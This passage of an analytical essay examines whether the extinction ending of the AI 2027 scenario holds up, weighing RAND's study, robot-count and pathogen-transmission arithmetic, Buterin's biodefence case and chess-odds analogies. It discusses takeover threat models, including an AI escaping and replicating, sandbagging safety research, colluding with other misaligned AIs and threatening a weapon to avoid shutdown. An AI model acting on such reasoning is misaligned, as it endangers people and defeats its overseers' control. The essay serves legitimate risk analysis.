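The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They "could find no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, according to their report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the farmland.

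Some people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer's report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team could not tell how an AI would bring it about.

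They were less definite about disease. They could not determine whether an AI-made pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer goes further in his article, where he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and thinks an AI could probably achieve nearly 100% lethality with a combination of pathogens. He gives no calculation for this, so the report's more cautious wording seems the better guide.

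The article and the report agree that after releasing a disease, the AI would still have to infect or kill communities that had cut themselves off, which Vermeer calls the "key limitation". He thinks that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

That limitation is much smaller in AI 2027 than in Vermeer's account, if the infection stays hidden. Vermeer has in mind communities that isolate themselves when they see a deadly pandemic coming. In the race ending nobody sees it coming, so Consensus-1's drones have to kill only the people who were already out of reach and anyone who survived the spray.

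The RAND team also thought a capable attacker might realistically combine several methods. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as deadly if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at surviving towns. A small, poor population might also die out in a later natural disaster that a larger one would have survived. The race ending combines methods too, but with drones instead of nuclear weapons.

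### What an AI would need

The Sociable lists four requirements from the report. The AI would need the goal of causing extinction, a connection to key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and overlooking what it is doing. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

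Kokotajlo and colleagues give Consensus-1 all four before the attack begins. Persuasion comes first, and by 2030 people have agreed to nearly everything the AIs asked for. Consensus-1 then has little left to hide except its plan to kill them.

The AI also controls physical systems, because AIs run the factories in the special economic zones. An AI might not have to build its own machines. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But stolen robots would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which humans might still be producing.

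Surviving without human maintainers is the most demanding of the four requirements. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations, replace the parts that break and make the replacements. The RAND team writes that if disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

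In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that a system named Agent-2 might be able to escape, break into servers and install copies of itself. AI 2027 calls this surviving and replicating "autonomously", but it is much weaker than the independence Consensus-1 later has, because the servers would still depend on human electricians. Consensus-1 can do without the electricians only because it has a robot economy that repairs and expands itself.

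Specialists disagree about how close such an economy is. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine Asterisk about when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks this is nearly imminent. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, the AI in AI 2027 would destroy itself by killing humanity, and an AI that cared about its own future would not attempt it.

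The requirement that the race ending meets least well is that the AI must aim at extinction. Vermeer stresses that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Consensus-1, however, kills people because they occupy land it wants, which gives it a reason to clear cities and farms but not much reason to kill submarine crews or people in bunkers. It might aim at extinction if it inherited Agent-5's instruction to eliminate potential threats, though a few hungry, unarmed survivors would pose little threat to a world full of robots.

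The scenario's defenders could plausibly answer that Consensus-1 would need only a very slight reason to send drones, because doing so would take almost none of its resources. But Lifland's argument for mercy also assumes that sparing people would take few resources, so this point does not favour either choice.

No current AI comes close to meeting all these conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that existing systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, which suggests some of these abilities are developing.

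The RAND report is therefore weak evidence for or against the race ending. The RAND team mostly asked what would stop an AI in a world like ours, while AI 2027 describes a world where those obstacles are gone. The report mainly helps readers of AI 2027 see which assumptions to question. Someone who thinks robots will not be running entire supply chains by 2030 has a good reason to reject the killing as written, whatever they believe about disease.

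### Whether there would be enough drones

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give the number of drones that hunt the survivors, but the 32 million robots that the factories could add by mid-2030 allow a rough test. That total assumes that output starts at 12 million a year and doubles smoothly every year for a year and a half:

12 million × (2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 32 million

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so this would be one robot for roughly every 5 square kilometres. If they stood in an even grid, nobody on land would be much more than 1.5 kilometres from the nearest one.

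On the scenario's assumptions, Consensus-1 would not run short of robots, and this does not depend much on the growth rate. If production stayed at a million a month, there would be 18 million new robots by mid-2030, or one for every 8 square kilometres. If the scenario's starting figure were ten times too high, there would be about three million, or one for every 47 square kilometres. Both figures are far larger than the 10,000 or 20,000 people who might be left in isolated groups.

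Having enough robots would not guarantee that the AI could find everyone. The average density of robots on land leaves out the sea, which covers 71% of the planet and is where the submarines are. It also ignores depth, although a robot could stand directly above a sealed shelter without detecting it. And it counts robots that weld car bodies the same as drones that could cross a rainforest.

Most of the robots would also be busy with other work, such as the factories they build in the story, and an AI that wants to expand would not stop everything to look for a few thousand people. If it assigned one robot in a hundred to the search, each would have to cover about 470 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Barbados. Such a search seems far less certain to succeed, at least at first.

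But the factories would keep running, and on the same assumptions they would produce another 49 million machines in the year after the attack. Consensus-1 could have some of them built for this purpose. Most of the isolated groups would also have to come out for food eventually. People who already live off the forest would have the best chance of staying hidden for decades, but AI 2027 does not mention them.

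These figures make the drone attack more believable than the ending's half-sentence mention suggests. But they depend entirely on the robot economy. Without it, the 32 million robots would not exist, and survivors would face only the dangers that follow any terrible pandemic.

### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND asked the wrong question. It says people usually seize power by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered.

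On this view, an AI could take control in a similar way and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment under the post adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years. The comment also claims that historical genocides have shown that killing a whole population is easy once someone controls it, even with simple technology.

The argument about time is a good answer to RAND. Vermeer's team judged each method largely by whether it could kill everyone before the survivors dispersed and adapted. If the AI cannot lose power, it can try again after an attack that leaves 800,000 people alive. No single weapon then has to kill everyone, which would be very hard for a disease to do.

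The comparison with the Netherlands is less convincing. The Dutch surrendered to an occupier that wanted most of them alive and working, and people who expected to die anyway would have much less reason to give up. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, but most of the roughly 25,000 to 30,000 who went into hiding survived. They depended on neighbours who took great risks for them, and the occupation ended after five years. The example therefore contradicts the claim that control makes complete killing easy. It does support the Observatory's emphasis on time, because people hiding in the race ending would have no neighbours to help them and no liberation to wait for.

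The Observatory also thinks RAND exaggerated the need for robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do its work. People may be enough to start a pandemic, but they could not finish an extinction, because those who did the killing would still be alive at the end. Even if an AI ordered one part of humanity to destroy another, as the comment suggests, it would need machines or an inescapable environmental effect to kill whoever was left. Control of industry could provide these, which is the clearest thing it adds to a disease.

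Several readers were dissatisfied with the Observatory's post. One wrote that it needed a concrete example. Another thought that even a superintelligence would have limited tools, and that the post should have started by describing a strategy that works. This reader also accused the Observatory of unfairly changing the question from extinction to loss of control. The last complaint is partly fair, because RAND had set out to study extinction, and an AI that takes control won't necessarily kill everybody.

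AI 2027 had given a concrete example two months earlier. It describes how the AIs gain control of industry, what they build with it and how they use it against people. But it sets the killing in 2030, although an AI with unlimited time could have let the population dwindle over centuries. Consensus-1 wants the land people live on, but that is a modest reason to hurry for an AI that has previously been willing to wait for years.

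### If control is complete, and if it is not

Consensus-1's robots make it hard to see why the story depends on a bioweapon. If Consensus-1 controls everything, it can kill people with its machines and hardly needs a disease. If there are places or armed forces it does not control, some people there will survive the disease, so the disease is not enough.

The first half of this dilemma is sound, but it barely weakens the larger claim AI 2027 makes. The robots could already overpower humanity, so a disease would improve the AI's odds only slightly, though an AI as careful as Consensus-1 might still want the improvement. A reader who finds the pathogens absurd could assume that the drones do all the killing, and the outcome would be the same.

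Consensus-1 could release its pathogens while some regions were still beyond its reach, then extend its control afterward. Its robots would double in number every year or so, whereas human populations have rarely doubled in less than about twenty years. Survivors would be safe only if they could stop that growth or keep out of its way permanently. Incomplete control is therefore a lasting obstacle only where something can hold the AI back, such as a rival power with its own factories.

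In a third case, between these two, the AI can survive without people but cannot yet defeat them. A disease would make an enormous difference here, because it would change the ratio of people to robots almost overnight. The table compares the 32 million robots with the number of people left alive, first if all the robots were available and then if only one in a hundred were.

| People alive | All robots available | One robot in a hundred available |
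|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (before the attack) | 250 people per robot | 25,000 people per robot |
| 80 million (99% dead) | 2.5 people per robot | 250 people per robot |
| 800,000 (99.99% dead) | 40 robots per person | 2.5 people per robot |
| 20,000 (isolated groups only) | 1,600 robots per person | 16 robots per person |

Head counts are a crude measure of strength, because eight billion people with armies and power stations are more dangerous per person than hungry survivors without either. The disease would therefore be even more useful to an attacker, since it would break up armies and governments as well as kill people.

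An AI with only a million robots, just able to maintain itself, would face 8,000 people for every robot, so an open war would be a serious gamble. If a disease killed 99.99% of humanity first, the robots would slightly outnumber the survivors. If the robots then doubled every year, there would be 32 million after five years. A pathogen would make victory both faster and much more certain, and the robots would give the AI time to kill the survivors.

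*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay by an AI risk writer, lists the reasons someone might think an AI needs molecular nanotechnology: it would keep the AI's actions secret until the final strike, kill people too quickly for them to interfere, and free the AI from depending on humans. In the race ending, the pathogens and their delayed trigger provide the secrecy and speed, and the robots provide the independence, so the AI needs both to replace nanotechnology.

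How often this middle case would occur depends on how much industry an AI needs to sustain itself, which nobody knows yet. If a million robots and a few chip factories are enough, an AI might spend years able to survive without people but unable to overpower them. If it needs something close to the whole of today's economy, it would probably be able to overpower humanity by the time it could survive without us, leaving hardly any period in which a disease would be decisive.

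A pathogen makes sense in the middle case, but that case does not describe Consensus-1 in 2030. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 waits until its advantage is overwhelming, and by then it has little need for a biological weapon. The weapon would have suited an attack in 2029 better, but attacking then would have been a gamble, because the AIs' industry might still have needed human help.

### Whether hidden survivors would matter

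Someone defending the race ending could accept that the drones might miss a few people but argue that humanity would still have lost for nearly every purpose. A few hundred survivors in a forest or a mine could not threaten Consensus-1, retake the factories or rebuild a civilization in a world the robots had already filled.

That is a reasonable account of defeat, but it drops the claim that everyone dies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent human disempowerment as separate outcomes. A world with scattered, powerless survivors would count as collapse and disempowerment, but not extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also judge a catastrophe's severity partly by how much "recovery capacity" is preserved, and these survivors would have very little.

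Some hidden survivors would not undermine even the claim of extinction. A nearly all-male submarine crew would probably leave no lasting population, and a few hundred survivors would still count as extinction under the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, which is far higher. But a forest people of several hundred, who grow their own food and raise their own children, could last for centuries, and if they did, the species would not be extinct in the sense that matters here.

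The reply also fits the plot poorly. If the last few thousand people would not matter to Consensus-1, it has no reason to send drones after preppers and sailors, and it would not be killing everyone on purpose. If it does send the drones, it must think that survivors matter, or dislike leaving them for some reason that AI 2027 does not give.

An indifferent AI might leave people alone, but only until it wanted their land. By 2030 in the scenario, it has already built over the prairies and the icecaps.

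## Whether defences could make the attack fail

In the race ending, a dozen new pathogens infect almost everyone without setting off an alarm, although people already have cures for most diseases. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) treats this as the weak point of the plot. Buterin disputes that a superintelligence could easily kill everyone, because its victims would have new technology too. He does not dispute that AI might advance very quickly or that a superintelligence might be dangerous, though he expects slower progress.

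### Buterin's case

An infographic in AI 2027 shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading. Buterin argues that a civilization with medicine that good would also be much better at stopping infections. He thinks AI 2027 lets the leading AI gain almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were.

He lists defences that people are already developing. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or destroy pathogens in indoor air. With automatic tests, people could learn within hours that they are infected. Sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample, can find viruses that nobody knew to look for. Treatments could strengthen the immune system against infections in general. Buterin estimates that these defences together would cut the R0 of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20, perhaps more. By 2030, he would also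 expect wearable devices that make and inject treatments on the spot.

He concludes that a bioweapon is unlikely to give the AI a clean victory. He still thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he does not promise that humans would win it cleanly. But he argues that defences can be useful without guaranteeing such a win, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attempt an attack that would probably at least partly fail.

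Buterin's biological defences would not protect against the insect-sized drones that AI 2027 expects by 2029. He thinks drones could not win as suddenly as a bioweapon could, and that it is easier to see how people would defend against them. This part of his case is weak because those drones can also attack without warning.

### Checking the numbers

To illustrate his estimate, Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives no source for any of the three figures.

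An 18-fold reduction in transmission would cut an R0 of 15, the middle of the textbook range for measles, to about 0.8, and the disease would die out. It would cut an R0 of 18 only to 1, the borderline between spreading and dying out. A tenfold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, would cut an R0 of 15 only to 1.5, so the disease would keep spreading. His claim that these measures would stop measles is therefore right only towards the top of his range.

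If the defences worked that well, the attack in AI 2027 would fail. When each case infects an average of 15/18 other people, a single initial case leads to about six cases in total, since 1/(1 − 15/18) = 6. Infecting all eight billion people would take more than a billion initial cases, so the infection could not spread to nearly the whole population.

However, the factor of 3 depends on people learning that they are infected and staying away from others. In the race ending, nobody learns this. Without that factor, the reduction is only 4 × 1.5 = 6, which lowers an R0 of 15 to 2.5. The final-size relation then predicts that about 89% of people would catch the disease.

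The other 11% are about 860 million people. Under the same relation, only about 2,400 people would escape a disease with an R0 of 15 if there were no defences. Defences that fail to stop an epidemic could still save hundreds of millions of people from infection, so Buterin's case for partial failure is much stronger than his case for stopping measles.

These calculations assume that every building has the equipment. If clean air reached only the places where half of all transmission happens, it would reduce overall transmission by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6, instead of 4. All three measures together would then achieve a factor of 7.2, and an R0 of 15 would fall only to about 2.1. Even perfectly clean air in those places would only halve transmission, so installing ordinary equipment everywhere would help more than installing perfect equipment in those places alone.

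Nobody knows the R0 of AI 2027's fictional pathogens, so nobody can calculate whether the defences would hold. But filters and lamps have a clear advantage against a dozen diseases at once because they work before anyone has identified the diseases.

### When a likely failure would deter an AI

Whether an AI would be deterred depends on what a failed attack would cost it. Suppose complete control is worth 1 to the AI, continuing peacefully is worth a, and a failed attack leaves it with f. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the AI gains by attacking only when:

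p > (a − f)/(1 − f)

Suppose peace already gives the AI 90% of what it wants. If failure would cost it everything, it should attack only if it is more than 90% sure of success. Buterin has this situation in mind, where a powerful AI has a lot to lose. But if the AI would still have 85% after a failed attack, any chance of success above one in three is enough.

Consensus-1 is closer to the second situation. After a failed attack, people would know that it wanted to kill them, but it would still own the factories and most of the robots. Deterrence works only if survivors can seriously damage the AI, and good filters do not give them that ability. An AI that values reliability might postpone the attack, but in the race ending a delay helps Consensus-1 because its robot economy keeps growing.

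Deterrence makes more sense against a weaker AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that good defences could amount to "deterrence by denial", making biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems. He was discussing an AI that might gamble on devastating humanity and rebuilding afterwards. If most people survived with their governments and power stations intact, they could shut such an AI down.

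Defences could also weaken the threat of an attack. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a rogue AI could threaten to release a weapon unless it was left running. That threat would have less force against a country whose essential workers already had good masks.

### What the defences would need

Buterin recognizes that better equipment is not enough. He thinks the defences would save no more than a small community of hobbyists if Consensus-1 controlled all the world's security forces, could hack every defence at once, or had so much influence over information that nobody wanted to prepare.

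He thinks control of the security forces could end up either centralized or dispersed. Police are highly centralized in some countries and local in others, and AI will probably force all of them to reorganize. Governments could buy everything from one supplier, or they could combine local systems with open-source technology that anyone can inspect. In the race ending, governments have chosen badly, since AIs have worked inside both the American and Chinese armed forces since 2028.

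Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most specialists about defending against hacking. He expects defenders to win in the long run because developers with powerful bug-finding tools can fix their software before releasing it. He cites falling bug rates, but this evidence is thin because it comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. His better argument is that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be less powerful than AI 2027 assumes.

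By that argument, secure code may be possible, but people would still have to get it from someone they could trust. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity by the autumn of 2027. Humans chose it because it was the best hacker available and they feared Chinese spies. An AI that runs the company's defences does not have to break through them.

Buterin's proposed defence against persuasion is to give people AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example. He doubts that everyone would adopt such tools in time, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key company staff did. Kokotajlo objects that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the assistants would be as untrustworthy as the AI they were meant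 to check.

### Who would build them

The same objection applies to the medical defences. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a bioweapon, if a trustworthy AI and its company were working on the defences. But AI 2027 has no such AI. The cures of 2029 come almost entirely from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's systems or their descendants, all of which are misaligned, and Kokotajlo thinks they would sabotage any device that threatened their plans.

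A population can receive very advanced medicine without being able to make it, which answers Buterin's charge of inconsistency. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. But in the plot the two strongest AIs have agreed to replace themselves with Consensus-1, so the second-strongest is no longer a rival.

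Tom Davidson, who researches the risk of AI takeover, replied under Kokotajlo's post that people might notice if the AIs withheld useful defences. OpenBrain's staff, who do not want to die, could ask their AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had missed, that would be a warning sign, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson thought it unlikely that the company would go to so much trouble, and was unsure how much it would help.

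Kokotajlo expected some employees to conclude that the AI was evil, but did not think they could persuade enough of their colleagues. He compared this to OpenAI, which could invest in better ways of sharing power over AI if its leaders cared strongly about the issue. Outside experts could list ten good measures the company is not taking, but this would not produce a consensus that the company is evil. Consensus-1 could likewise fund many impressive safety projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

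Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison fitted only if the doubters were few. If nearly all of civil society and the American government pressed OpenAI for change, he expected the pressure to have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if a company's whole staff distrusted the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

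AI 2027 supports both sides. Agent-4 sabotages only the small part of safety research that might expose it, which is the kind of selective withholding that Kokotajlo describes. But it gets caught when another AI finds that it does some safety tasks better after researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. So sabotage can leave traces, as Davidson says, but in the story OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 anyway.

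Yudkowsky questioned whether people would build defences in time. He had not read Buterin's post and was answering the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why, if that hope is right, nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to stop risky laboratory research on pathogens, let alone invest heavily in defences.

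This is good evidence that governments prepare badly, and cheaper technology would not necessarily change that. Another commenter guessed that fewer than 1% of people would have prepared for an attack. One per cent of humanity is 80 million people, so poor preparation might stop the disease alone from causing extinction, but not the drones that follow.

Kokotajlo suspects that a real attack would be messier than the one he wrote. He also argues that surviving the first strike would not mean winning the war. France might keep its power grid safe from hackers, he writes, but it would then have to defeat an army of robots that Consensus-1 had built with the industry of both the United States and China. Buterin does not answer this. Even if his defences would stop the attack as AI 2027 depicts it, humans could still face an enemy they cannot beat.

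### Why the answer depends on who holds power

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree much more about how many independent powers exist than about biology. If Consensus-1 makes, installs and programs lamps that cut transmission a thousandfold, the lamps protect only the people it chooses to protect. If an honest AI of similar strength controls half the world's factories, much weaker lamps could leave hundreds of millions of people alive, with an ally able to fight for them.

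People disagree about how far behind the honest AI could be and still defend against the attack. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be too long, because the stronger AI could find an unexpected strategy or sabotage the defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had an AI it could trust. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would itself set a company back by more than three months.

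Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be tolerable because a cleverer attacking AI would still need years to build physical infrastructure, as the defenders would. This argument is good for the period before the robot economy exists, but it is weaker in 2030, when one side already has the factories and the other would have to start building them.

Having more AI companies would not help if all their AIs were misaligned. Finnveden thinks such AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Abram Demski says that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might turn out similar. He also thinks a superintelligence would find a better method of killing than any that humans suggest.

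Davidson asked why the AIs would side with one another when any one of them could expose the rest in return for a reward. Humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, whereas an AI that is breaking the law to seize power has trouble proving that it will keep its word. Finnveden favoured trying to make such deals, but he thought there was a less than 50% chance that humans would make a generous offer even if it would prevent a takeover. He also doubted that people could tell which of several superhuman AIs was telling the truth. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that humans might not.

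*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, explores this. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, because several real companies seemed close together at the start of 2026. AI 2027 had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. The later scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

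Competition helps at first, because a rival company's AI, Elara-3, tests Agent-4 and becomes increasingly confident that it is misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and that copy forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI. The copy later spreads its software around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments. In this story, having several companies gives humans a better chance of catching a dangerous AI, but it also gives that AI potential allies. Like AI 2027, the story illustrates what could happen and is not independent evidence that it would.

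Buterin and Kokotajlo both worry about the idea that one dominant, well-behaved AI is the only path to safety, and both think it is becoming riskier to treat open-source AI as simply bad. But Buterin wants to put most effort into making the world less vulnerable instead of hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo disagrees, replying that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armour, and that the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy whatever other defences exist.

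### Where the defences stand

The most developed plan for worst-case pandemics is much less futuristic than Buterin's. In *The Four Pillars* (2025), Snyder-Beattie proposes better masks, cleaner buildings, early detection and quick development of treatments. He thinks the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. These are targets he set when the work was at an early stage.

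He reasons that every pathogen has to get into a human body, so a physical barrier can work even against diseases nobody has thought of. He grants that an attack can cost thousands of times less than the defence against it. But he imagines ten people in connected boxes, where the attacker can infect only the person in the first box. The defender may be unable to save that person, but can build walls to protect the others. This would be harder in the race ending, because the attacker has been everywhere for years and does most of the building.

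Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubbery masks that filter out at least 99% of particles. If the masks also filter exhaled air, two people wearing them would cut transmission between them by a factor of about 10,000 (100 × 100), far more than Buterin's factor of 18. A wearer can use the same filters for six months, and he thinks the masks would last 10 to 20 years in storage.

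He wants to stockpile 30 million of the masks for American workers who keep power, water and hospitals running, at a total cost below $500 million. That is less than $17 each. The masks sold for about $20 to $80, but he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described the stockpile as an early idea, with a new nonprofit still looking for people to run it.

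Germicidal ultraviolet light, which Buterin includes in his factor of 4, is further from widespread use. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of it and sees it as part of a longer-term plan. He did not think lamps could be everywhere within two years. For an emergency he suggests glycol vapours, which fog machines already use. In the best conditions they might cut the pathogens in the air by a factor of 10,000, but fresh air carries the vapour away, so he expects a factor of about 30 in practice. He also wants more research on the effects of breathing the vapours for long periods.

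Ordinary filters may be the simplest defence. Snyder-Beattie estimates that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and his team has looked at making filters from household insulation. This works in theory, but nobody had tested it properly, and he could not name anyone working on it full time.

Detection has made more practical progress. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, was sequencing wastewater from more than 20 areas of the United States in 2025 and taking nasal swabs in Boston. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it, which he called "not very good".

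His target is to detect an outbreak when 0.1% of people are infected. If infections double every three days, they take about 27 days to grow from 0.1% of people to half, but only about 17 days from 1%. The extra ten days could decide whether masks reach people in time. But even a warning at 1% would be a huge improvement over AI 2027, where the infection spreads silently. Consensus-1 would have to either trigger the deaths early, when perhaps 80 million people were infected, or let the rest of humanity prepare.

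Governments must also be able to use the equipment. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the exercises, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The exercises exposed gaps in capability and problems within institutions, even though the participants faced a human accident, not a superintelligence that was advising them.

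### If the attacker runs the factories and networks

Snyder-Beattie designed his plan for a world in which factories, laboratories and communications still belong to people. In the race ending, most of them belong to the attacker, which affects some defences much more than others.

| Defence | Would it work without a warning? | If the attacker ran the factories and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled respirators | No, because nobody would be wearing them | Existing masks would work until the filters ran out |
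| Ultraviolet lamps and building filters | Yes, if already installed and running | Older equipment would work while it had power |
| Glycol vapours | Only if already in use | Local supplies would work until they ran out |
| Sequencing of wastewater | Yes, its purpose is to provide the warning | Only independent laboratories could be trusted |
| New vaccines and treatments | No | The attacker could withhold or spoil them |

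The most reliable defences are simple objects that people made before the AI took over and can check for themselves. A respirator, for example, has no software, so it can't be switched off remotely. But it only protects people while they wear it, and the warning to put it on would probably come from sequencing machines, databases and health agencies that Consensus-1 could control. A small laboratory with old equipment and no internet connection might still detect the infection, but it would then have to convince people who trust the AI far more than they trust the laboratory.

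Lamps and filters that run all the time avoid this problem because they do not need a warning. They would have to be in most buildings by about 2027, before the AIs took over manufacturing. They would also depend on electricity, which Consensus-1 could cut off. But doing so would alert people, so the AI might prefer to leave them running and accept that fewer people would be infected.

Snyder-Beattie presents his plan as a way to gain time for scientists to develop treatments. The extra time helps people wearing masks in an ordinary pandemic. But in AI 2027 the attacker owns the best laboratories and its robot economy doubles in a year or less, so the survivors would face a much larger army after six months of clean air.

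## Whether the extinction conclusion depends on the method

Good filters, lamps and masks might defeat the pathogens in the race ending. Kokotajlo's argument against Buterin does not depend on those pathogens, though, because he expects a misaligned superintelligence in Consensus-1's position to win some other way. This view generalizes to method-independence, the claim that the case for expecting extinction holds whatever method the AI uses to kill people. If the claim is true, refuting the bioweapon scene refutes only one example of how extinction could happen.

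### The premises

An argument for method-independence needs three premises:

1. The AI can overpower humanity.
2. Its goals give it a reason to remove humans, or no reason to spare them.
3. Some adequate means of killing everyone exists.

Philosophers can discuss the danger from AI without mentioning a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024), by Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, reviews reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power, that they might get it and that this could lead to catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then list four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers might keep AI weak, people might ban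 the research, the AI's goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. The list doesn't include a case in which a powerful, hostile AI tries to kill everyone and fails.

That omission makes sense if "extremely powerful" already means able to kill everyone. But then the premise about power is very strong, because it assumes an answer to the question RAND wrote a whole report on.

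The premises also leave gaps. An AI could become impossible for humans to stop or remove and still fail to find the last forest village. An AI with no reason to spare people might not kill them either, unless its other activities happened to be deadly. The premise about goals covers whether it would choose to spare humans, which no argument about methods can settle. The premises about power and means are easier to examine. Their defenders compare a contest between AI and humanity to chess, point to the number of possible routes to extinction, or argue that industrial growth could kill people without any weapon.

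### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of a person playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though predicting its exact moves would require being as good at chess as Stockfish.

Demski made the same argument against Buterin in the comments under Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that the method a superintelligence chose would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with".

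The prediction about Stockfish is safe because chess has fixed rules, both players start with the same pieces, and programs have been beating people for decades. A conflict between humans and an AI would have none of these features. Chess players can make the starting forces unequal, though, when a strong player gives a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish with handicaps. He estimates his own Elo rating at about 1,100, while a grandmaster needs at least 2,500 and Stockfish has about 3,550. The Elo formula gives him a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, he played about 20 games before his first draw and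 another 30 before his first win. He concludes that intelligence can't overcome a large enough imbalance of resources.

Stockfish is a poor test of that conclusion because it is not designed for odds games. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay explained that a program can do far better from a bad position if it assumes that its opponent plays like a strong human, who makes mistakes. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, has versions that work this way. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes how quickly they improved. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara easily beat the first version, which played without a knight. By December its developers had given it a network trained for odds games, and it easily beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's.

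The best players in the world then did even worse in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds versions, reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Fabiano Caruana had lost. Hikaru Nakamura lost at knight odds (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025) and later at rook odds (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

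| Program's handicap | Human opponent | Time for each human | Score (program first) |
|---|---|---|---|
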